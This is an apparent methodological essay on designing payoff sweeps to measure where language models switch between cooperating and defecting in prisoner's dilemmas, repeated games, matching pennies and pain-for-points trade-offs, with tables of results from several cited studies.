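Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice temptation more when they can compare several games. People may also guess that the experimenter expects them to react when the payoffs change. In a payoff sweep on a language model, if each question starts a new conversation, the model sees one payoff table at a time, like the participants who played a single game. If one prompt contains the whole series, the model can compare the tables, like the participants who played all eight games. The same model could produce different choice curves under these two procedures, so an experimenter should use only one of them when comparing models.

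On average, people also responded much less to temptation than the invented agents did. With R = 500, raising T from 600 to 800 is equivalent to raising it from 3.6 to 4.8 when R = 3. Agent A's cooperation rate would fall from 77% to 3% over that range, while the human averages fell by at most 11 points. One reason is that an average combines people with different switching points. Among the students, 25% defected in all eight games and 8% cooperated in all of them. Averaging several language models would flatten their choice curve in the same way. Individual students were also inconsistent. At least once, 31% of them cooperated in a high-temptation game but defected in the matching low-temptation game, in either order.

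The participants' estimates of each other's behavior shifted with the payoffs, which would cause an error in the two-sweep method for finding q. Among students, an increase of 0.1 in EFF raised the expected likelihood of cooperation by 1.6 percentage points, and the same increase in TEMPT lowered it by 1.5. At those rates, lowering P from 1 to 0.5 would raise q by less than 0.03, and the method would estimate q at about 0.53 instead of 0.50. That error is small, but a language model's expectations could be more sensitive to the payoffs than the students' were.

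### Choosing the range

Each value of the varied payoff is a rung of the sweep. The main rungs should preserve the order T > R > P > S, so if R = 3, T should stay above 3.

In repeated games, T should also stay low enough that 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players can do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With R = 3 and S = 0, the limit is T = 6. In Affonso's harsh game, where T = 7, players who alternate average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. A cooperation rate of 50% in that game could therefore come from two agents that are coordinating perfectly. (The switching point itself also changes in a repeated game, because it depends on the chance of another round.)

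This condition can also affect results in one-shot games. Mengel found that RISK best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the data using only the 36 of 73 games that met both conditions, the estimated effect of RISK fell by more than 80% and was no longer statistically significant. A sweep that crosses the limit may therefore mix two kinds of game in which people, and perhaps models, respond to different incentives.

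The experimenter should add a few questions with known answers to check that the agent understands the payoffs. These are easiest to find when the other player has already cooperated. At T = 2.5, cooperating gives both players 3 points, while defecting gives the agent 2.5 and the other player nothing. Only an agent that wanted to hurt the other player would have reason to defect, so frequent defection suggests that the agent has misread the table. At T = 7, defecting gives the agent more and produces a larger total, 7 points instead of 6. An agent that still cooperates may have a fixed rule of cooperating or dislike unequal outcomes, so cooperation here is weaker evidence of a misreading. Both questions lie outside the main range, and the experimenter should analyze them separately.

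Finally, the rungs should not all be round numbers. With rungs only at 3, 4, 5 and 6, agents A and B would differ clearly only at T = 4, where A cooperates 40% of the time and B 69%. An agent might also treat a round number as a cutoff, or recognize T = 5 from the many published examples that use it. Rungs such as 3.85, 3.95, 4.05 and 4.15 would show whether an apparent switch at 4 is there or slightly to one side. Multiplying every payoff by 100 would remove the decimals, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling can change how often a model cooperates.

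## Sweeping temptation in the prisoner's dilemma

A fixed sweep, in which the experimenter sets the payoff levels in advance, is the simplest way to draw a choice curve. For agents A and B, the temptation payoff T varies while R stays at 3, P at 1 and S at 0.

### Running the sweep

The experimenter doesn't yet know where the curve falls, so the first pass should cover a wide range in large steps. Eight rungs from T = 3.1 to T = 5.9, spaced 0.4 apart, stay above R and below the limit of 6. If A and B each played 20 times at every rung, they would on average cooperate about this often:

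| T | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 19 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B cooperates | 20 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both curves fall mostly between 3.5 and 4.7. The second pass adds the same rungs there for both agents, for example every 0.1 from 3.55 to 4.65. The rungs above 5 give little information about the switching point, but they confirm that the curve reaches zero and stays there.

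Every call uses the same prompt template, with the value of T left blank. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that would suit a sweep. It labels the two actions L and R, lists both players' points for each of the four outcomes, and includes an instruction to reply with one letter and no explanation. It never mentions cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. T belongs in two places in such a template, as the agent's points when it alone defects and as the other player's points when the agent alone cooperates. Filling in only one of them would give the two players different incentives.

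Each call should start a new conversation, because an agent that can see its earlier answers may repeat them for consistency.

The experimenter should also randomize the order of calls across agents and values of T. If the calls ran from low T to high T and the provider updated the model halfway through, the two halves of the curve would come from different versions of the model.

The labels need shuffling too, because a model may prefer a particular letter or whichever option comes first. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two actions. Pal and colleagues always used L for cooperating and listed it first, so a preference for L would look like cooperation. In their one-shot game, Llama 3.3 chose L in 50 of 50 calls. The letter doesn't fully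 determine Llama's choices, because Llama chose L only 11 times in the first round of a repeated game when the prompt told it to exploit the other agent. But without calls that swap the labels, we can't tell how much the letter contributed.

Some replies will contain no readable choice, and how the experimenter handles them can move the measured switching point. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a simulation that retries once and then records a defection. If 10% of agent A's replies were unreadable at every rung and the experimenter counted them all as defections, A's measured curve would cross 50% at T = 3.84 instead of 3.9. If all of B's replies were readable, the measured gap between the agents would be 0.36 instead of 0.3. It is safer to repeat the call until the agent gives a valid answer, as in *Modeling Human Behavior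 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, and to report how many calls failed at each rung.

Repeating a call is informative only if the answer can vary. Pal and colleagues made 50 calls for each decision, with the temperature at zero for every model except GPT-5, which ran at high reasoning effort. Gemini still gave mixed answers, but in the payoff sweep Claude gave the same answer in all 50 calls for each decision. With 50 identical answers, the standard 95% confidence interval for how often the model gives that answer runs from 93% to 100%. This interval applies only to the same prompt, and a slightly different prompt could still produce the opposite answer 50 times.

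### The threshold in a repeated game

In a one-shot game, an agent that cares only about its own points has no reason to cooperate when T is above R, but in a repeated game it may have one. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that the other player uses permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. That player cooperates until the agent defects, then always defects.

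An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round. Later rounds count for less because the game may end before they happen, so the expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + ... = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

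δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Solving the same condition for T gives the switching point:

T* = (R − δP)/(1 − δ)

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.5, T* is 2.5/0.5 = 5. At that temptation, cooperating forever is worth 3/0.5 = 6 points, and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6.

The threshold rises quickly with δ, from 3 when δ = 0 to 3.67 when δ = 0.25, 6 when δ = 0.6 and 21 when δ = 0.9. Since T should stay below 6 in this game, a sweep can find a selfish agent's switching point only if δ is less than 0.6. An agent that gives the other player's points a weight of *a* has a threshold (1 + *a*) times a selfish agent's. The one-shot switching points of A and B implied weights of 0.3 and 0.4. With those weights, they would switch at 6.5 and 7 when δ = 0.5, which is outside the range, and at about 4.8 and 5.1 when δ = 0.25, which is within it.

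The formula gives the highest T at which permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation, but two players could still both defect at a lower T if each doubts that the other will cooperate. Suppose a selfish agent believes that the other player uses permanent retaliation with probability q and otherwise always defects. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.5, its threshold becomes T* = 6 − 1/q. This is 5 if the agent is certain that the other player uses permanent retaliation and 4 if it thinks the two strategies are equally likely.

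An experimenter can remove that doubt by telling the agent what strategy it faces. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) did this with people, who knew they were playing against a computer program that used permanent retaliation. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75 and P = 30, so the critical δ was 45/90 = 0.5. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. People cooperated in 48% of first rounds, although doing so was optimal in only a third of the games. The same setup would be a useful check on a language model, because an agent maximizing its points should switch at a known value of T.

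Human players also need practice before the continuation probability δ affects them much. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth. A model that starts every call in a new conversation gets no practice within the experiment, so a weak response to δ would not by itself distinguish it from people.

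The prompt should give the value of δ, because otherwise the agent has to guess it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines experiments in which every game lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the current round number. They cooperated in 89% to 95% of decisions throughout. This can be the best response to a partner who reciprocates when the last round is unknown, but backward induction would make it a mistake if the players knew which round was last.

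### Raising the cost of cooperating

Pal and colleagues studied how five models changed their strategies in a repeated game as the payoffs changed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. The researchers asked each model for five separate decisions, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, instead of having it play whole games.

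Before the sweep, five models were tested with the standard payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 calls. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in what they did after a defection. GPT-4o never cooperated again, for example, while Claude defected only if the other player had just exploited it, a strategy called Forgiver.

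In the sweep, mutual cooperation earned 10 points and cooperating with a defector earned 0. Defecting earned 10 + x against a cooperator and x against a defector. Pal and colleagues tried every whole number x from 0 to 10, with 50 calls for each decision, or 2,750 calls per model.

Raising x raises both T and P, so the sweep changes more than temptation. Whatever the other player does, an agent that cooperates gives up x points, and the other player gains 10. At x = 10, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, and the dilemma disappears. A model that stops cooperating as x rises may be responding to the larger temptation or to the shrinking benefit of mutual cooperation, and the sweep can't separate the two.

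Changing both payoffs has the advantage that, in a one-shot game, the agent's belief about the other player doesn't affect its choice. The agent gives up the same amount by cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects, so an altruistic agent switches at x = 10a. In a repeated game, belief matters again because the value of future rounds depends on how the other player will respond.

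The next table, based on the counts that Pal and colleagues list, shows where each model's cooperation rate fell below 50%:

| Situation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | never | x = 7 to 8 | never | x = 9 to 10 | never |
| Both cooperated | never | never | never | x = 9 to 10 | never |
| Only the other player defected | always below | always below | always below | always below | several crossings |
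| Only the model defected | never | always below | always below | just above x = 3 | never |
| Both defected | x = 9 to 10 | x = 1 to 2 | x = 1 to 2 | x = 5 to 6 | x = 8 to 9 |

Claude barely responded to the payoffs. It used Forgiver at every x up to 9, then at x = 10 stopped cooperating after mutual defection, going from 50 of 50 calls to none. Using Forgiver left it open to exploitation when x was above 5. A player who always defects against Forgiver gets 10 + x in one round and x in the next, an average of 5 + x, while steady cooperation earns 10.

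GPT-4o changed only its response to mutual defection, dropping abruptly from 47 cooperative choices at x = 1 to 5 at x = 2. GPT-5's response to mutual defection changed gradually, from 49 cooperative choices in 50 calls at x = 1 to 36 at x = 4 and 24 at x = 6. It kept cooperating in the first round until x = 10, where the count dropped from 48 to 8. Gemini's cooperation after mutual defection fell at low values of x, and its first-round cooperation fell at higher values.

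Llama's responses were erratic. After the other player alone had defected, it cooperated in all 50 calls at x = 0, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, 5 at x = 5 and 47 at x = 10. Chance could not plausibly produce swings this large with 50 independent calls at each x, but it could explain smaller reversals, such as GPT-5's rise after mutual defection from 19 at x = 8 to 24 at x = 9. Fitting a curve to Llama's answers would still give a switching point, but a meaningless one, so the experimenter should look at the plot before fitting.

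The prompt for this sweep described the interaction only as lasting "several rounds", which makes the switching points harder to interpret. With these payoffs, the critical continuation probability is x/10. A selfish agent that expected permanent retaliation would therefore switch at x = 5 if it assumed δ was 0.5, and at x = 9 if it assumed δ was 0.9. Gemini and GPT-5 may have different first-round switching points because they value the other player's points differently, or because they interpret "several rounds" differently.

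### One strategy with several switching points

A strategy for a repeated game specifies what to do in each situation, and an agent may be nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting in one situation but far from indifferent in another. After mutual cooperation, defecting puts a profitable relationship at risk. After mutual defection, there is no such relationship to protect, and cooperating pays off only if the other player also returns to it. An agent will therefore often stop cooperating at a smaller payoff sacrifice after mutual defection than after mutual cooperation, as Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. Each situation has its own choice curve, so an agent that looks back one round can have up to five switching points.

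Two models can behave similarly in one situation and quite differently in another. After mutual defection, Gemini and GPT-4o both switched between x = 1 and x = 2. In the first round, Gemini switched between x = 7 and x = 8, while GPT-4o still cooperated in every call at x = 10.

An average cooperation rate mixes these curves in proportions that depend on the opponent. At x = 5, GPT-5 always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so two copies of it would cooperate in every round. It never cooperated just after being exploited, but cooperated 74% of the time after mutual defection. At those rates, the same agent with the same payoffs would cooperate in only about 43% of rounds over a long game against an opponent who always defects. To compare agents, an experimenter should therefore describe the previous round in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did, and run a separate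 sweep for each situation.

This takes five times as many calls, and even five curves may not capture the whole strategy. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, the number of decisions rose to 21. With one round of history, Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With two, it always defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. An invented history can also put an agent in a position it would never reach by itself. GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so it would never defect first, but an invented history could still include it exploiting a cooperator in the previous round.

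### Varying the chance that the game ends

In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues returned to the standard payoffs and added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round: 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude used Forgiver throughout. Llama cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and almost never otherwise. GPT-5 was less willing to cooperate after exploiting the other player as the game became shorter, with 43, 42, 39 and then 9 cooperative choices out of 50. Gemini cooperated less in the first round. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear pattern. (Two tables in the paper give different counts for Gemini and GPT-4o, but both show Gemini's decline and GPT-4o's irregularity.)

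Pal and colleagues treat Claude's lack of response as a failure to adapt. This is partly fair, because Forgiver is open to exploitation whenever the game might end. But the payoffs give a critical δ of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so permanent retaliation can support cooperation at all four stopping probabilities, although only just at 50%. A model that kept cooperating in the first round was therefore not necessarily ignoring the change. Claude does respond to the prospect of future rounds. It cooperated in all 50 first-round calls when the stopping probability was 50%, but in none of 50 calls in the one-shot game, which corresponds to a stopping probability of 100%. Its switching point probably lies between 50% and 100%, a range Pal and colleagues did not test. Llama cooperated every time in both games.

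Gemini responded more clearly in an experiment that moved δ across the critical value. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs in tournaments with stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. At 75%, δ is 0.25, well below the critical value, and Gemini defected unconditionally. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the stopping probability rose from 10% to 25%.

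Merely mentioning a stopping probability can also change a model's strategy. When the prompt said only "several rounds", Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 calls after exploiting the other player. When the prompt gave a 1% chance of ending after each round, it never cooperated in that situation, although such a game lasts 100 rounds on average. Pal and colleagues note that Akata and colleagues had earlier found an even stronger effect in GPT-4, which defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, however small. Prompts used to compare values of δ should therefore all state the stopping probability in the same words, with only the number changing.

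Another control is to replace the random ending with a fixed number of rounds equal to the average. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, paired continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 with games of exactly 1, 2 and 4 rounds. An agent that behaves the same in both is responding to the length of the game rather than to uncertainty about when it will end. Pal and colleagues found that their models responded little to a known ending. In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never defected.

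### A grid of games first played by people

Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) repeat an experiment in which more than 500 people played one-shot games at a festival in Barcelona in 2014. R was always 10 and P always 5. T took every whole value from 5 to 15, and S every whole value from 0 to 10, which makes 121 games. Each model played every game 20 times. Llama also played an extended set of 441 games, with S and T both running from 0 to 20.

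Each row of this grid holds S fixed and varies only T, but the rows also include games that are not prisoner's dilemmas. In the original grid, only the 25 games with T above 10 and S below 5 are prisoner's dilemmas, so each relevant row has five usable values of T. In the extended grid, each has ten.

To measure how well the models matched people, Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared cooperation rates across all 121 games:

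| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Llama predicted human behavior better than the equilibrium did, while Qwen stayed close to the equilibrium. But about four-fifths of the games were not prisoner's dilemmas, so a high correlation with human behavior could come mostly from games in which cooperating is plainly the better choice. Such a correlation doesn't establish that Llama and people respond to temptation in the same way.

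As T increased, Mistral's cooperation fell when T passed R, whatever the value of S, while Llama's fell when T passed S and again when it passed R. Each drop came where two payoffs changed order, so the drops may reflect a simple rule about which number is larger. The switching points of A and B lie above R and depend on how far T exceeds R. For T above R, Cera Palatsi and colleagues report only that Llama's cooperation declined unevenly as T increased. They present the results as heat maps and don't estimate switching points.

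The answer format had a large effect. When Llama had to reply with just a letter, its choices looked almost random across the grid. A pattern emerged when it could write out its reasoning, and became clearer when the prompt guided it through the comparison of payoffs. In the final version, Qwen also checked each answer for logical errors, and Llama had to replay games whose answers failed. A model that answers at random has a flat choice curve, so an experimenter who sees one should try a longer answer format before concluding that the model ignores payoffs. (Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and still got orderly answers from most of their models, which were larger.)

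The checking step makes the results harder to interpret. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose the checking prompt that produced the most cooperation in games with S at least as large as T, where cooperating is the only sensible choice. That is a reasonable test of whether a model understands the rules, but a filter tuned this way might also favor certain choices in a prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could test for this by plotting the choice curve with and without the rejected answers.

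The steps are also too coarse to separate similar agents well. R − P is 5 in this grid and 2 in the game that A and B play, so one point of T here corresponds to 0.4 points there. If rescaling has no effect, A would switch at T = 12.25 and B at T = 13, less than one step apart.

Very few published studies vary T alone, and even fewer vary it in small steps. Pal and colleagues changed P along with T. Kundu and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs or increased the benefit of cooperating, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports only the effect of multiplying all the payoffs.

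## Sweeps in other games and trade-offs

Several studies have swept quantities other than T, such as how similar two players are, the size of a prize or the intensity of a penalty. These sweeps are most informative when the experimenter repeats them at several values of a second quantity, which is called a crossed design. Any explanation of why an agent switches should then predict how far its switching point will move as the second quantity changes.

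For example, if agent A is sure the other player will cooperate, the altruism model gives T* = (1 + a)R. Raising R from 3 to 4 should move A's switching point from 3.9 to 5.2. If A instead follows a simple rule of defecting whenever it would gain more than 0.9 points by doing so, its switching point should move only to 4.9. A sweep at R = 3 alone can't separate these explanations, because both predict a switch at 3.9.

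### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues ran a crossed design of this kind on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In an early version of the prompt, they said only that the model was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, and models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. In the final version, they explained that the similarity score measured how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, that each agent was trying to maximize its own points, and that both could see the score.

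To predict the switch, suppose an agent treats the score s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice it does, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. If the agent cooperates, it gets R with probability s and S the rest of the time. If it defects, the partner defects in either case, so it gets P. Cooperating pays when

sR + (1 − s)S > P, or s > (P − S)/(R − S)

With S = 0 and P = 1, this becomes s > 1/R. The predicted switching point is 50% for R = 2, 20% for R = 5 and 10% for R = 10.

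In all three games T is R + 1, so defecting on a partner who decides independently gains 1 point, whatever that partner does. The threshold therefore stays at 1/R even if the agent expects an independent partner to cooperate some of the time.

Some agents should never switch. The calculation treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its partner will choose, an approach known as evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. It defects at any level of similarity because its choice doesn't cause its partner's.

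### What the nine models did

Kundu and colleagues collected 10 answers from each model at each similarity score. Each answer gave a probability for each action, as in the games without a score. Nearly all the models defected in those earlier games.

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual switch to full cooperation |
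| Qwen 3.5 27B | Steady rise to full cooperation |
| GPT-4o | Mixed answers throughout, with slowly rising cooperation |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to 0% |

The first six models in the table all defected at 0% and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Under the formula, an agent is indifferent at 50%, so it first predicts full cooperation at the 60% rung. Some models therefore switched about where the formula predicts, and others switched later.

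GPT 5.4 mini's flat curve probably reflects its decision rule rather than a threshold the sweep didn't reach. Even at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting was dominant for both players and that both would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes made the same argument, but in other answers it calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff. Claude may have relied more on the dominance argument as the score approached 100%, although Kundu and colleagues don't establish why its cooperation fell. Its curve crosses 50% twice, so a single switching point can't describe it.

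Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four reasoning-effort settings. It switched most gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort, where it defected below 50% and cooperated above.

### Changing the payoffs to test the formula

Models may also have switched late because they assumed that a partner who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one, as a few answers did. Cooperating then earns sR + (1 − s)S and defecting earns sP + (1 − s)T, which puts the threshold at 75% in the original game. A model that reasoned this way would first cooperate fully at 80%.

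Raising R separates the two assumptions much better than the original game does:

| R | T | Threshold if the partner otherwise decides independently | Threshold if the partner otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 55% |

Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models on the games with higher R. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. This fits the first assumption and rules out the second for these three models. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected. Claude began cooperating at lower scores, but its cooperation still fell at very high scores.

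Altruism could also lower the threshold, because cooperating reduces the agent's payoff by 1 point in every game while the partner's gain rises with R. The models' written reasoning is some evidence against this explanation. A separate model classified this reasoning and found that concern for the agent's own payoff was important at every similarity score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent.

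A crossed design can also include a change that should have no effect, such as multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves (P − S)/(R − S) the same. Kundu and colleagues did this and found no qualitative change in the models' behavior. They also replaced the points with a ranking of the four outcomes, which gives no numerical threshold. The overall pattern was similar, with less cooperation during the transition. The models had usually filled in the missing numbers themselves, most often with the standard payoffs.

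The formula did worse in a public goods game with three players. Each player could contribute 1 point, and the game multiplied all contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 of its own point, so it loses 0.5. If each of the other two players does the same with probability s, the similarity, their contributions add an expected 2 × 0.5 × s = s. Contributing should therefore have the higher expected payoff when similarity is above 50%, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity upward, but DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both partners will do the same as the agent. That may make a model less likely to contribute, but it doesn't change the expected payoff.

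### The limits of ten samples

Ten samples per point are enough to show that the models differ, but not to measure a switching point precisely. The reported standard errors reach 17 percentage points. If each answer were either "cooperate" or "defect", 5 cooperative answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true rate from 19% to 81%, and 10 out of 10 with a rate as low as 69%. On the same assumption, the true rate at Claude's peak of 70% could be from 35% to 93%. Its later fall to 0% is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, and it appeared again when the payoffs changed.

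The distance between rungs is also a limitation. Two models with sharp switches at 52% and 58% would give the same answers at every rung. The predicted thresholds for R = 5 and R = 10 are only one rung apart, so the results show that raising R lowered the switching point a lot, but not that it fell by exactly the predicted amount. Steps of 2 percentage points between 0% and 30% would test this better than more samples at the existing rungs.

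More data would not show how the models interpreted the score. In another version, Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from a particular benchmark, or from coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores were random. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized the random scores as uninformative, but at 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The word "similar" may itself encourage cooperation, in which case the switching point doesn't measure only how the model weighs probabilities. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude always defected. When the prompt named a benchmark, Claude's cooperation rose steadily instead of rising and then falling.

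### Matching pennies

A sweep can also test for a response that game theory says shouldn't exist. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can exploit a predictable opponent, so in equilibrium both choose at random, using what game theorists call a mixed strategy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used an asymmetric version that the economists Goeree and Holt had earlier tested on people. Each cell shows the Row player's prize and then the Column player's, in multiples of a base prize:

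| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

(Here k is the prize multiplier, not the steepness of a choice curve.)

Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, and these are equal when p = 1/2. Row must therefore play Top half the time to keep Column from favoring either side, whatever the value of k. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row expects qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. In equilibrium, a larger prize for Row should therefore make Column play Left less often, while Row's choice curve stays flat at 50%.

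Foster tested k = 2, 4 and 8 with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, all hypothetical. The study covered six models, each playing both roles, with 12 prompt versions that varied the letters naming the actions and the order in which they appeared. For each combination of prizes and role, Foster collected 480 answers from each open-weight model and 120 from each commercial one. These are the results at the $100 base prize when the models reasoned before answering:

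| | Top, k = 2 | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 2 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50% | 96% | 97% | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49% | 62% | 98% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 98% | 93% | 52% | 19% | 19% |
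| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 96% | 98% | 48% | 38% | 32% |

Every model responded strongly to its own prize. People do too. In the game equivalent to k = 8, 96% of Goeree and Holt's participants chose Top. Foster summarizes the response as the slope of a line relating the probability of choosing Top to the natural logarithm of k. The equilibrium slope is 0, but the six models had slopes between 0.33 and 0.36, which means the probability of choosing Top rose by about 24 percentage points each time the prize doubled.

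These nearly equal slopes do not reflect the clearest difference between the models. At k = 4, Gemini chose Top 62% of the time and the others at least 96%. Because 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, the slope depends only on the results at 2 and 8, where Gemini resembled the rest. Comparing switching points would have revealed the difference, but measuring its size would require more rungs between 2 and 4.

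A Row player who expects Column to choose Left with probability q should switch to Top at k = 1/q. A player who thinks Column's two actions are equally likely should therefore switch at k = 2, so a strong response to the prize could come from this simple belief. Gemini switched later, possibly because it expected Left less often. It may also have recognized the game, since 42% of its Row answers at k = 4 mentioned Goeree or Holt by name. Every other model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Experimenters who sweep a well-known game should check whether the models recognize it.

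At k = 2 the game is symmetric, and the models nearly always broke the tie by choosing whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its Row answers. The rates at k = 2 averaged 50% because each action was listed first in half the prompts, not because the models chose at random. A 50% cooperation rate in a payoff sweep could arise the same way, so the experimenter should look at each prompt version separately before averaging.

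### Models that cannot follow their own mix

Foster also tested whether the models could randomize by asking them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 2/3, and another letter the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter in all 960 answers, and Luna did so in all but 6. An agent that concludes it should cooperate with 70% probability may therefore cooperate in nearly every call, which would make its choice curve look steeper than its preferences are. Asking agents to state their probabilities, as Kundu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

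Showing the models their earlier choices didn't make them random either. When the prompt asked for equal probabilities, all 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. This is another reason to run each call of a sweep in a new conversation.

Access to a random number generator let all six models follow the stated probabilities closely. In the game itself, the models that used the generator consistently lost most of their response to the prize. The slope fell to 0.02 for Haiku and Nemotron and to 0.04 for Luna. Gemma used the generator in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but only 7% at the higher prizes, and its slope remained at 0.35. A model's curve can therefore be steep or nearly flat depending on its tools, so agents in a comparison should all have the same tools.

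### Trading points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes an early threshold experiment in which language models faced no opponent. Nine models chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They were told that the goal was to maximize points, but that choosing 3 would also cause "a momentary feeling of pain". One version rated the pain from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst imaginable. Another used eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model answered every version 50 times at a temperature of 1. In a control without pain, all nine chose 3 every time.

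The idea came from research on animals. Elwood and Appel shocked hermit crabs and found that they left high-quality shells at 17.7 volts on average, but low-quality ones at 15 volts. This is a crossed design that sweeps voltage and also varies shell quality. Keeling and colleagues varied the pain but kept the points fixed, so avoiding pain always meant giving up 1 point. Giving 5 points for the painful option would have tested whether a larger reward raised the switching point.

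The next table shows how often five of the models chose 3 on the numerical scale, out of 50 answers or occasionally slightly fewer:

| Pain level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 50 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
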